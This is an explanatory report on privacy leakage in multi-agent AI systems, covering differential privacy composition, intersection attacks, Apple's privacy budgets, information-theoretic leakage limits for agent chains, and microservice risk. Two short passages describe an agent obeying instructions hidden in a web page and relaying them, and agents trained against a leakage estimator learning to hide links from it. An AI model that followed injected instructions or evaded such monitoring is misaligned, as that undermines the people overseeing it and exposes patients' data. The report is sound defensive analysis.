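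### When agents handle different people

The total can also stay low if no two agents use data about the same person. Suppose three agents each handle a different third of the clinic's patients and publish a count with an ε of 0.5. Removing one patient changes only one agent's input, so the limit for that patient is 0.5 rather than 1.5. McSherry proves the general rule, known as parallel composition, that the total is the largest loss from any single agent, however many agents there are.

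The clinic's scheduling, insurance and reminder workers do not qualify for parallel composition, even if they share no fields. One patient's appointment time, diagnosis and phone number go to different workers, so removing that patient changes all three inputs and the privacy losses add. Designers usually split a task among agents by job, and each job tends to need something about the same person. To benefit from parallel composition, a designer has to divide the patients among the workers instead.

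Data can overlap even when their record numbers differ. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey of agents that serve one user over time, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) warn that the separation must hold for whatever the designer wants to protect. If a patient's kidney disease appears in a booking, an insurance claim and two saved notes, a procedure that limits privacy loss to 0.5 for each record limits it only to 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the diagnosis.

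The privacy limit can also depend on how the clinic assigns patients to agents. McSherry's rule compares a database with and without one person. The clinic might instead want to hide which of two diagnoses a patient has. If it assigns patients to agents by diagnosis, changing a patient's diagnosis moves them from one agent to the other. This changes both agents' inputs, so the limit is the sum of the two agents' privacy losses.

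### k-anonymity and the intersection attack

k-anonymity addresses the weakness that Sweeney exploited in Massachusetts. Before publishing a file, its owner blurs details such as postcode and age, for instance by replacing exact ages with "under 30", until every record matches at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows these details about a patient then finds at least k records that could be hers. The owner usually leaves the sensitive column, such as the diagnosis, exactly as it was.

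Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, show what can happen when two hospitals in the same city each publish such a file. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, knows her postcode and knows that she recently visited both hospitals. The employer looks up the group that fits her in each file:

| File | Records that fit Alice | Conditions in those records |
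|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (k = 4) | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two records) |
| Hospital 2 (k = 6) | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two records), cancer (two records) |

Only AIDS appears in both groups. If Alice went to both hospitals for the same condition, the employer now knows what it is.

Both hospitals kept their promise, since one file contains at least four matching records and the other at least six. But a k for the two files together can't be calculated from the separate values of 4 and 6. The combined protection depends on how much the two lists of conditions overlap, which neither hospital can check without seeing the other's file.

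Ganta and colleagues tested the attack, which they call an intersection attack, on two sets of census records, Adult and IPUMS. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately, treating occupation as the secret. With a k of 5, the attack on Adult narrowed occupation to one possibility for about 12% of the shared people and to at most four for more than 60%. On IPUMS, it narrowed occupation to one possibility for about 60% and to at most four for about 95%.

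The difference between the datasets probably comes largely from their lists of occupations. Adult has 14 occupations and IPUMS has 247, and two groups are less likely to share a wrong answer by chance when the list is long. Medical diagnoses also come from a long list, so hospital files may be closer to IPUMS, the worse case.

These rates assume that the attacker can always find a person's group in each file. Some anonymisation methods guarantee this. For one that does not, a simple rule found the right group for about 70% of people. The rates also include people whose group had only one occupation in a single file, so combining the files did not cause every exposure. However, the rates are for two files, the fewest an attacker can combine, and with a small k, exposure rose clearly when the attacker had three or four.

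A larger k made the attack less successful, as did stricter variants that require a mix of sensitive values within each group, but both made the files much less useful. In the IPUMS data, the average group had 45 people under plain k-anonymity with a k of 10, about 450 under one variant, and nearly 1,300 under another. The attack still narrowed down many people's occupations.

Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in k-anonymity, because its designers never meant it to protect people who appear in several independent files. Agents that work on the same patients routinely create that situation. Differential privacy still works there because its limit on privacy loss holds whatever else an observer knows, including other agents' results. Each agent's designer can therefore choose an ε without seeing the other agents' data, and someone can add up the losses afterwards.

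### Apple's small losses and large daily total

Someone has to add up the privacy guarantees, however. In 2016 Apple began using differential privacy to learn which emoji people chose and which new words they typed. Each device added noise to the data before sending it, so that Apple would never receive the raw data. At first Apple did not publish its values of ε.

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by taking the Mac software apart and watching it run. The loss per item was 1 or 2, which is within the range that researchers commonly use. The settings for the four uses that Apple had announced permitted a much larger loss each day:

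| Data | Loss per item | Items allowed per day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet collect links into apps, so their real daily maximum was 6. iPhones collected the links but allowed only one new word a day, so their maximum was 14.

The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages would send ten noisy records in the next report and ten more in the one after. Over 30 days, a Mac's privacy-loss limit of 6 a day adds up to 180. That permits a factor of e^180, a 79-digit number, which is no practical limit. The advanced formula of Dwork and colleagues does not reduce it, because the privacy loss per item is more than 0.7.

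Apple objected that the researchers had added up the privacy losses for all types of data as if somebody could piece the records together, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. Apple also pointed out that people had to opt in, and that it did not keep IP addresses and stored the data for a limited time.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* later set out the argument in more detail. The differential privacy guarantee applies to each event, such as typing one emoji. Records arrive without device identifiers, and a restricted server discards IP addresses and any link between records. After that, Apple cannot tell whether an emoji record and a website record came from the same person.

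Both sides can be right about different observers. An analyst who receives only the shuffled records cannot add up one person's privacy losses, because nothing shows which records came from the same person. Someone who controls the server before it discards the links, or who can read the reports on the device, sees that person's reports together, so the sum of the losses is the right limit for that observer. Apple's defence therefore depends on the server doing as promised, although adding noise on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

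Apple later became more open about its figures, but the loss for a single emoji rose from 1 to 4. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview for macOS High Sierra and iOS 11, lists an ε and a daily limit for most features. Emoji have an ε of 4 and health data types an ε of 2, each with one contribution a day. Word suggestions, lookup hints and two measurements of websites have an ε of 4 and two contributions a day. If each of these last four has its own daily limit, the method of Tang and colleagues gives a total ε of 38 a day.

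The overview lists no lifetime limit on ε. By comparison, AppleInsider reported in 2017 that Google claimed a lifetime maximum of 8 or 9 for its system in Chrome. In April 2025 Apple extended differential privacy to features that generate images and text, but its announcement included no value for ε.

Tang and colleagues also found a leak that the privacy calculation did not cover. The reports listed which features a person used and in which language, and the device added no noise to that information. A team of agents could have the same problem if it added noise to the figures in its messages but left the sender's and recipient's names visible. For example, a message to an oncology agent reveals something about a patient even if every number in it is noisy.

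### Budgets when later steps depend on earlier ones

Apple's engineers could set a fixed allowance for each feature in advance. An agent often cannot, because it decides what to ask next after reading the last answer and may not know how many questions it will need. In that case, a privacy filter can enforce a fixed budget by blocking any step that would exceed it. A privacy odometer sets no limit but tracks the privacy loss so far.

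PINQ contains a simple filter. Before it runs a query, it calculates the query's ε and compares it with the analyst's remaining privacy budget. If enough budget remains, PINQ runs the query and subtracts ε from the budget. Otherwise it rejects the query.

Suppose a coordinator has a privacy budget of ε = 2 for questions about a group of patients. It uses 0.5 on a count, finds the answer surprising and uses 1.0 on a more accurate count. It then asks for a third count at 0.75, which would bring the total to 2.25. The filter refuses, though it would allow the same question with more noise, at an ε of 0.5. An odometer would have allowed the third count and shown running totals of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.25. The refusal reveals nothing about the patients beyond what the earlier answers revealed, because the filter's decision depends only on the ε of each question and not on the data.

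For plain sums, this works even if the coordinator sets each step's privacy loss after seeing the earlier answers, because the losses still add up to no more than 2. Advanced composition is harder to use this way because its formula assumes that the number of steps and the loss per step were fixed beforehand. A coordinator that stops after 60 steps cannot simply enter 60 in the formula, since it may have stopped because the answers had become unusually revealing. A filter that uses the smaller total from advanced composition needs a proof that allows for such choices.

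Either tool works only if it tracks every access to the data. Apple's Macs kept a separate balance for each type of data, with no overall balance. They also subtracted one for every record they sent, although a new word carried twice the privacy loss of an emoji. If each agent in a team keeps its own budget in the same way, all of them can stay within their limits while the total privacy loss for a patient grows with every agent. A shared budget avoids this but must be protected from tampering. On a Mac, anyone with full administrator rights could raise the balance by editing the database.

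### Why ordinary agent messages carry no epsilon

A privacy filter can subtract a step's privacy loss, ε, from the budget only if that loss is finite. When a coordinator copies a diagnosis from a record into a message, the probability that the message is "kidney disease" is 1 if the record contains that diagnosis and 0 if it contains another. The ratio of these probabilities is infinite, so ε is infinite too.

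Language models choose their words partly at random, so their messages might seem to qualify. But nobody has set that randomness to hide a patient's data. Suppose a model names kidney disease with a probability of 90% when it is in the record, and with a probability of one in a billion when the record shows something else. The loss from those two words alone is

ln(0.9 / 0.000000001) ≈ 20.6.

That figure covers only one possible message. To state an ε for the agent, a designer would need a limit that holds for every message the agent could write and every record it could read. Testing a sample of messages cannot provide that limit.

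Adding enough noise to get a small ε would often make the message useless. An insurer needs the patient's actual procedure code, so a change in the record has to change the message. Differential privacy forbids this dependence. It suits results about many people, such as how many patients missed an appointment last month, but booking an appointment for one of them requires exact data. For tasks that need exact data, a designer has to control who receives it instead.

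Lahjouji and Colaco add that researchers developed differential privacy for single releases from stored data, whereas an agent interacts with live data over many steps. Composition can account for the number of steps, but only if each step is differentially private.

Some parts of an agent meet this condition. Lin and colleagues describe a method for agents that improve their own instructions by learning from private records. It scores several candidate instructions on those records, adds noise to the scores and keeps the best candidates. Another method generates the instructions with differential privacy on a trusted local machine, so that an outside company's model receives only the finished text. Both methods limit what someone can learn about the records from the results, but whoever runs the scoring or the local machine can still see the raw records.

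Lin and colleagues also derive a joint limit for an agent that both revises its instructions and reads from its memory, provided that each operation has its own limit. The joint limit fails once the agent consults its raw memory to act. For example, a scheduling assistant may remember a user's medical restriction and choose an appointment time that respects it. The booking service sees the time but not the memory or the instructions, and no ε limits what it can infer from the time.

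## How much a chain of agents can leak, measured in bits

Ordinary messages between agents have no finite ε, but mutual information, a measure from information theory, can still measure how much they reveal on average. If an observer sees only the output of the last agent in a chain, that output can reveal no more than the sum of what each agent reveals about its own data. An observer who also reads several of the messages between agents can learn far more than that sum.

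### What a bit measures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a patient has one of eight equally likely conditions, an observer needs three such answers to identify it, so the observer's uncertainty is 3 bits. Suppose a coordinator's message names the department that will see the patient, and each department treats two of the eight conditions. Two possible conditions remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the message has revealed 2 bits.

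In general, the uncertainty about a secret S is its entropy, H(S), which is the average of log₂(1/p) over the secret's possible values, where p is the probability of each. The mutual information between the secret and a message M is the average fall in uncertainty,

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer reads M. Mutual information is zero only if the message and the secret are independent, and it never exceeds H(S). The fall is only an average, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* (2016) illustrates with a case where one particular observation leaves the observer less certain than before.

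A message that copies the diagnosis has an infinite ε but reveals at most 3 bits in this example. However, a measure in bits is an average, so it can hide a serious disclosure. If 1% of the clinic's patients have HIV, the uncertainty about one patient's status is 0.08 bits. An agent could state every patient's status and still meet a limit of 0.1 bits per patient.

### Later agents cannot add to an early leak

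Suppose one agent sees a secret S and writes a message O₁, and the next agent reads O₁ and writes O₂. If the next agent has no other source of information about the secret, then

I(S; O₂) ≤ I(S; O₁).

By the data processing inequality, the next agent can rephrase or shorten the message it receives, but it cannot restore details that the message left out. If the first message, O₁, reveals 2 of the 3 bits about a diagnosis, O₂ and every later message reveal at most 2.

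The rule no longer applies if a later agent queries the patient database or reads a shared memory that contains the diagnosis. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could work out, rather than what most readers would notice. If O₁ contains a diagnosis code and O₂ spells it out as "kidney failure", the mutual information has not risen, but many more people can understand the message.

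*PRISM* (2026), a paper on detecting secrets in agents' output, instead measures the chance that a later agent repeats a secret word for word. That chance grows with the length of the chain, just as the chance of at least one leak grows with the number of channels. In the paper's tests, the leak rate rose steadily from one agent to four. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because each repetition gives observers another place to find the secret but contains no more information about it than the original.

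### Two messages that reveal nothing alone

The data processing inequality limits what each message in a chain can reveal, but not what an observer can learn by combining messages. Suppose a secret bit S is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One agent sends a random bit R. Another sends the exclusive-or of S and R, written S ⊕ R, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret S | Random bit R | Combined bit S ⊕ R |
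|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer who sees only R learns nothing about S. Neither does one who sees only the combined bit, because each of its values occurs once with S = 0 and once with S = 1. An observer who sees both knows S exactly. The mutual information with S is 0 bits for each message alone and 1 bit for the pair. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes this as the standard example of synergistic information, which is contained in the whole but in none of its parts.

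Agents could produce such a pair by accident. One message might give a patient's previous test result, and another might report only whether the new result is the same. If the two results are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, neither message alone reveals the new result.

Testing agents in groups can still miss a leak. Suppose nine agents each send a random bit, and a tenth sends the exclusive-or of the secret and all nine bits. All ten messages together reveal the secret, but any nine reveal nothing about it, so an auditor who checked every group of up to nine agents would find no leak. Cryptographers have used this property since 1979 to divide keys among several holders.

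Limiting each agent's mutual information, even to zero, therefore doesn't limit what an observer of all the channels can learn. Differential privacy's additive rule avoids this problem because each step's limit must hold with the earlier results fixed. The combined bit fails this condition because it reveals S completely once R is fixed.

### When leaks at most add

There is an important exception, which Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, state for messages that are independent given the secret. This means that for somebody who already knows the secret, reading one message gives no clue about what the others contain. In that case,

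I(S; M₁, …, Mₙ) ≤ I(S; M₁) + … + I(S; Mₙ).

Agents that each report on the same fact and make unrelated mistakes qualify, but the masking example does not, because anyone who knows S can calculate the combined bit from R.

The sum often overstates the total because the messages partly repeat each other. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a condition or not, and each agent's message is right about it 75% of the time. One message reveals 0.19 bits. Several messages reveal the following:

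| Messages | Sum of the separate leaks | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 2 | 0.38 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 10 | 1.89 bits | 0.84 bits |

The sum grows without limit, but the total leak can never exceed the secret's 1 bit. Wu and colleagues prove that if all the messages follow the same known pattern of errors, the part of the secret that remains hidden shrinks exponentially as messages accumulate, so the errors protect the secret only while the observer has few messages.

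### A limit that doubles with every agent

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) derives a limit on leakage from a chain of agents. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, a public or task-related input Dᵢ, and a secret Sᵢ that no other agent can access, then writes the output Oᵢ. The observer reads only the last output, Oₙ.

Let ℓᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) be what agent i's output reveals about that agent's own secret. If the secrets are independent of one another, the theorem limits the final output's leakage about all of them:

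I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2^(n−1)·ℓ₁ + 2^(n−2)·ℓ₂ + … + 2·ℓₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ.

If every agent leaks the same amount ℓ, the limit is (2^n − 1)·ℓ. The proof has five steps:

1. Take the secrets in order and measure what the final output reveals about each one to an observer who already knows the earlier ones. These amounts add up exactly to the total, by a rule called the chain rule.
2. By the data processing inequality, the final output reveals no more about Sᵢ than agent i's own output does. Call that amount Lᵢ, still for an observer who knows the earlier secrets.
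3. Lᵢ can be larger than ℓᵢ, because an earlier secret may have masked Sᵢ, as R masked S above. An observer who knows the earlier secret can remove the mask.
4. This excess is at most what the previous agent's output revealed about all the earlier secrets, which is at most L₁ + … + Lᵢ₋₁.
5. Therefore Lᵢ is at most ℓᵢ plus the sum of all the earlier L values. Each new agent can double the running total and add its own leak, so the first agent's leak doubles n − 1 times.

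### The same assumptions give a plain sum

The doubling disappears if the proof starts with the last secret instead of the first. Asif and Amiri do not give this derivation, but it uses their assumptions and steps from their proof.

1. Split the total into what the final output reveals about the last secret and what it reveals about the others to an observer who knows the last one:

   I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).

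   The term I(Oₙ; Sₙ) is ℓₙ.
2. For an observer who knows Sₙ, the final output depends on the earlier secrets only through Oₙ₋₁. By the data processing inequality, the remaining term is at most I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).
3. Agent n − 1 wrote its output without access to Sₙ, and Sₙ is independent of the earlier secrets. Knowing Sₙ therefore makes no difference, and the term equals I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).
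4. That is the original quantity for a chain with one agent fewer. Repeating the steps gives

   I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

If each agent leaks 0.1 bits, the two limits are:

| Agents | Asif and Amiri's limit | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 3 | 0.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 5 | 3.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 102.3 bits | 1.0 bits |

Both limits are valid, but the exponential growth comes from the method of proof, not from the chain. Suppose the first of two agents passes on its secret bit S₁ and the second outputs S₁ ⊕ S₂. Then ℓ₁ is 1 bit and ℓ₂ is zero, so Asif and Amiri's limit is 2 bits and the plain sum is 1. The final output is a single bit, so it can reveal at most 1 bit. Asif and Amiri's limit is higher because their proof counts the leak of S₁ twice, once for what it reveals about S₁ and again for its use in unmasking S₂.

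No general limit on the total leak can be lower than the sum of the individual agents' leaks. If each of five agents adds a 0.1-bit hint about its own secret and forwards all the earlier hints, the final output reveals exactly 0.5 bits.

The plain sum also holds if the secrets are related, as a patient's diagnosis and medication usually are. Knowing the last secret can then reduce, but not increase, what the previous output adds about the others, so the equality in step 3 becomes "at most".

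The choice of limit affects which agents a designer would protect most. Asif and Amiri conclude from their doubling factors that leaks by early agents dominate and need the strictest control. The plain sum gives every agent equal weight. If anything, an early leak may matter less to someone who reads only the final output, because later agents can drop the leaked information. Asif and Amiri's experiments compared protecting no agents, only the early ones, and all of them. Protecting all of them worked best, but the experiments did not test protecting only the late ones, so they do not show that early leaks matter more.

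### Shared inputs and other observers

Both limits assume that the agents' public inputs create no additional link between them. Suppose two agents receive the same random bit D as part of their public input. The first outputs S₁ ⊕ D, which reveals nothing about S₁ to someone without D. The second uses D to recover S₁ and outputs it. Neither output reveals anything about the secret of the agent that produced it, so both limits are zero, yet the final output reveals 1 bit about S₁.

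Asif and Amiri's formal conditions exclude this case because they require each output to depend on earlier data only through the output just before it. Real systems could easily break that condition, for instance by giving every agent the user's original request. A designer can correct the plain sum by measuring what each agent leaks to someone who already knows all the public inputs. In the example, the agent that outputs S₁ ⊕ D then leaks 1 bit, and the sum is correct.

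Neither limit covers an administrator who can read the messages between agents. If one agent outputs a random bit and the next uses that bit to mask its own secret, each agent's message leaks nothing on its own, but the message log reveals the secret. To measure the leak to the administrator, an auditor has to measure how much each message reveals beyond the messages before it. By the chain rule, those amounts add up exactly to the total leak.

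### What the experiments measured

Asif and Amiri also tested chains of two to five agents built on small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen1.5 4B and Qwen2 1.5B. They compared ordinary task training with training that also penalised each agent for revealing its secret. The table gives the results for Llama 2 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Agents | Average leak, ordinary training | Average leak, with penalty | Correct answers, ordinary training | Correct answers, with penalty |
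|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 95% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 87% | 81% |

Asif and Amiri give no unit for these leaks. Their formula appears to use natural logarithms. If so, one unit is 1.44 bits and the highest figure is about 1.5 bits.

The penalty cut the average leak by 87% to 89% and lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. An adversary who tried to infer the secrets from the outputs failed 42% of the time with two ordinary agents and 81% with two penalised ones. With five agents, the penalty raised the failure rate from 21% to 70%.

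Asif and Amiri's experiments do not test their theorem. The theorem takes each agent's leak about its own secret, ℓ, as given and limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together, which the experiments did not report. The figures that rose from 0.49 to 1.05 are averages of the ℓ values. Asif and Amiri interpret this rise as the amplification that their theorem predicts, but it suggests that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, which neither limit predicts.

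The agents' roles may have contributed to the increase, since each longer chain added a new kind of agent. Surprisingly, the average leakage kept rising even though the fourth agent rewrote the text to remove sensitive information and the fifth checked that the result complied with the rules. The increases did get smaller, from 0.21 for the third agent to 0.15 for the fifth.

Multiplying each average by the number of agents gives the plain-sum limit on what the final output can reveal, if the estimates are accurate and the assumptions hold. Going from two agents to five raises this limit from 0.98 to 5.25 with ordinary training, and from 0.12 to 0.70 with the penalty. The final output may reveal much less.

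The estimates could be too low. A small neural network produced them by searching for a statistical link between each output and the secret, and it can miss a link. Training agents against such a network might teach them to hide the link from it instead of removing the link. To check, Asif and Amiri trained a separate program to guess the secrets, and its accuracy fell towards chance as they increased the penalty. This result is encouraging, but a stronger program might have guessed better.

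The secrets in the MedQA test were numerical representations of private prompts, internal routing states and indicators of an agent's policies, not patient data. FinQA, a test with questions about company reports, used the same kinds of secrets. Leaking them would concern an operator that wants to keep its system's design private, but these results do not show how much a chain of agents reveals about a patient.

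A smaller test on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of everyday privacy dilemmas, used secrets closer to personal data, including whom the information was about and who would receive it. For four agents on Qwen2, the penalty reduced the leak rate from 73% to 34%. Asif and Amiri also report that the rate of helpful actions without a leak rose more than tenfold in most settings, but their figures do not support this. They calculate the rate by multiplying the share of helpful actions by the share without leaks. For the same four agents, that gives 23% with ordinary training, but their table lists 4%. With the penalty, the calculation and the table both give 51%, so the calculated rate roughly doubled.

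## What microservices show about splitting software into parts

The limits in bits apply to an observer who reads what agents send. An intruder who breaks into an agent can take everything it holds, including data it never sent. Software engineers have faced a similar risk since they began dividing programs into small services. Splitting a program can greatly reduce what one break-in exposes, but only if the parts hold different data and an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. Nobody seems to have tested whether split programs expose more data overall than undivided ones.

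### How far services resemble agents

A monolith is an application that developers build and release as a single program. A microservice architecture divides the application into small programs, called microservices, that each do one job and exchange messages over a network. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of running microservices, Minna and Massacci (2023) explain that one attraction is being able to replace a single microservice and leave the rest alone, whereas changing one part of a monolith means releasing the whole program again.

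The clinic's software could be a monolith, with one program and one database for appointments, insurance and reminders. It could also be split into three microservices that each store their own data. The reminder service would then request the list of the next day's appointments from the appointment service.

An application's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get in or get data out. Each new service adds to the attack surface because it has its own network address, settings and passwords. An intruder who breaks into one service may use its connections or passwords to enter others, which security specialists call lateral movement.

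Like microservices, agents in a team exchange messages, and many hold passwords for databases and outside tools. But agents' messages are much less predictable. A programmer decides which fields a service sends, so the appointment service returns the same fields every time, and anyone with the code can check which ones. An agent composes each message as it runs, so it may include a diagnosis in one run and leave it out of the next.

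The boundaries between agents can also be weaker than those between microservices. Microservices usually run in containers, which isolate each service's processes, but two agents may just be two sets of instructions that one program sends to the same language model. Anyone who breaks into that program gets both agents' data.

Agents also give an intruder another way to move between parts of a system. An intruder normally needs a stolen password or a flaw in the code to take over a service. But an agent may obey instructions that the intruder has hidden in a web page, then repeat them in an ordinary message to the next agent.

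### Ten parts with a 2% risk each

Suppose an application has ten parts, and an intruder has an independent 2% chance of breaking into each one in a given year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%, compared with 2% for a monolith that holds all the data and has the same risk as a single part.

| Design | Chance of any break-in | Chance of losing everything | Expected share of data lost |
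|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten parts, a different tenth in each | 18.3% | almost zero | 2% |
| Ten parts, a full copy in each | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

If each part holds a different tenth of the data, the expected loss is 10 × 2% × 1/10 = 2%, the same as for the monolith. But small losses become more likely and a total loss becomes nearly impossible. In 16.7% of years the application loses exactly one tenth of its data, and in 1.6% it loses more. An intruder would have to break into all ten parts to take everything, and the probability of that is 0.02^10, or about one in 100 million billion.

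If each part holds a full copy of the data, a break-in at any one of them exposes all of it, so the split makes full exposure about nine times as likely.

A patient's risk depends on how the clinic divides the data. If each part holds the full records of a tenth of the patients, each patient has a 2% chance of exposure. If each part holds a few fields about every patient, each patient has an 18.3% chance of having some data exposed, though probably only the few fields in one part.

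In the model, a small part is as easy to break into as the whole monolith, but in practice a smaller program may well have fewer flaws. If each part had a risk of only 0.2%, the chance of any break-in would be 2.0%. The expected loss would be 0.2% with separate data and 2.0% with full copies. Ten parts with full copies are therefore riskier than the monolith unless each part is about ten times harder to break into.

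The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *Security Challenges of Complex Space Applications* (2024), which draws on interviews with experts, recommends microservices because a break-in at one service does not automatically affect the others. But it adds that other services may contain the same faulty component. If all ten parts shared every weakness, an intruder would get into all of them or none, and the chance of losing everything would be 2%, as for the monolith. Agents that run on the same language model may be close to this case, since a trick that works on one could work on the rest.

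### When an intruder can move between parts

Lateral movement weakens the protection that separate data gives. Let m be the chance that an intruder in one part can move directly to any particular other part. A part stays safe only if nobody breaks into it and nobody reaches it from the other nine. If all these events are independent, the chance of losing its data is

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.02m)^9.

Because each part holds a tenth of the data, this is also the expected share of all the data lost:

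| Chance of moving to another part (m) | Expected share of data lost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 18.3% |

At 100%, dividing the data gives no protection, because every break-in leads to all ten parts. The two middle figures are too low if the intruder can continue from the second part to a third.

A shared administrator password would put m close to 100%, however carefully a designer had divided the data. So would giving ten agents the same database account with access to every record. The agents' prompts may contain different fields, but an intruder who takes over any one agent can fetch the rest.

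### What studies of microservices have measured

The argument that microservices are riskier comes mainly from reasoning about their design. *Microservice Vulnerability Analysis* (Jayalath, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) lists 126 kinds of weakness drawn from 62 studies, which were selected from 2,242 search results. Some of these weaknesses exist only because the application has several parts. For example, services often find one another through a shared directory, and an attacker might add a false entry to it or pose as a genuine service. Jayalath and colleagues conclude that each service is a possible way in and that a break-in can spread quickly.

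A catalogue like this shows how a split application can fail, but not how often it does, so it cannot show that microservices are breached more often than monoliths. A similar search for weaknesses in monoliths might produce an equally long list.

Jayalath and colleagues also ran three scanning tools on four open-source demonstration applications, including an online shop and a book management system. The tools reported 1,667 known flaws in total, but this figure adds up the three tools' results, so it may count the same flaw more than once. It also depends heavily on the tool, since one reported 1,239 flaws and the other two 214 each. The researchers did not scan a monolith for comparison.

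Many of the flaws have little to do with splitting. The three most common kinds, which account for 357 of the findings, let an attacker insert commands or scripts into an application's input. Monoliths have such flaws too, so Minna and Massacci leave attacks on web applications out of their survey. Only 43 findings concern the directory of services or the way the network separates them. However, tools that look for known flaws in software components are poorly suited to finding a badly divided network, so such faults may be more common than the count indicates.

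The wider literature has similar gaps. In *Microservice security*, a systematic review in *PeerJ Computer Science*, Berardi et al. (2022) selected 290 of 1,704 publications from 2014 to 2020. They describe a larger attack surface as a drawback of having more services, but 52% of the 290 were purely theoretical, and only nine considered privacy. They also found no established way to identify the threats that arise when developers convert an older application to microservices, which is when a comparison would be most useful.

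Minna and Massacci narrowed 807 papers to 48 and found no studies of security problems in how information flows among services, which are the closest counterpart to over-sharing among agents. They found only two benchmark studies, one that tried three common web attacks on some microservices and one that compared the speed of networking software rather than its security. Their survey also excludes attacks that start from inside the system, so it offers little evidence about lateral movement.

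Nobody seems to have built the same application as a monolith and as microservices, attacked both versions and published a comparison of the losses. Jayalath and colleagues cite studies that compare the performance and scalability of the two designs. Company breach records would be a poor substitute for a security experiment, because large users of microservices such as Amazon and Netflix attract attackers for reasons unrelated to their architecture.

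Some risks that researchers attribute to microservices may come from running software in containers rather than from splitting it. Minna and Massacci note that their conclusions may also apply to a monolith that runs in containers. To separate the two sources of risk, an experiment would have to run the monolith and the microservices on the same kind of infrastructure.

### Services that send too much

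Services can pass on more data than necessary, even though their interfaces are fixed. A programmer may find it easier to return a whole customer record than to write a separate request for each purpose. *Avoiding Excessive Data Exposure Through Microservice APIs* (Genfer and Zdun, 2022) proposes a way to work out how many data fields services need to exchange. The method calculates simple measures from the source code without running it, so developers can repeat the check whenever they change the code. Case studies on two open-source systems showed that the method was feasible.

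Genfer and Zdun want to limit the damage after a break-in. Encrypting the connection would not do that, because the service has to decrypt the data it receives before using it.

This check relies on code that determines which fields a service sends. If a service sends twelve fields, the clinic could fix it by changing a few lines and would then know that every later message contained only two. The clinic would have to keep checking the messages of an agent that writes free text.

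### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, provides the clearest evidence that splitting software can make it safer. In its original design, the process that handled a connection kept full control of the computer throughout the session, so a programming error anywhere in that process could give an attacker the same control.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the process in two. One half, the monitor, keeps the special privileges. The other half, the child, handles all the network traffic, and until the user has logged in it has no privileges and cannot read the computer's files. When the child needs something that requires privileges, it has to ask the monitor, as in this simplified login:

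1. The child asks the monitor for a digital signature to prove the computer's identity. It receives the signature but never the private key.
2. The child asks whether a user name is valid.
3. The child passes on the password, and the monitor checks it.
4. If the password is correct, the monitor starts a new child that has that user's ordinary privileges and nothing more.

The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, and the list changes as the login proceeds. If it receives a request not allowed at that stage, it shuts down.

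After the split, 32.3% of the code still ran with special privileges, counting the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25%. Provos and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of new programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, and complicated code tends to contain more of them.

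Provos and colleagues also examined five known flaws, three of which allowed an attacker to take over the computer without logging in. The split would have contained all five. One was in an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The analysis covers past flaws and does not count actual break-ins. But some of the flaws were unknown when the new version was built, so it cannot have been designed around them.

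The new version improved security with only about 3,000 extra lines of code and changes to 2% of the existing lines. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

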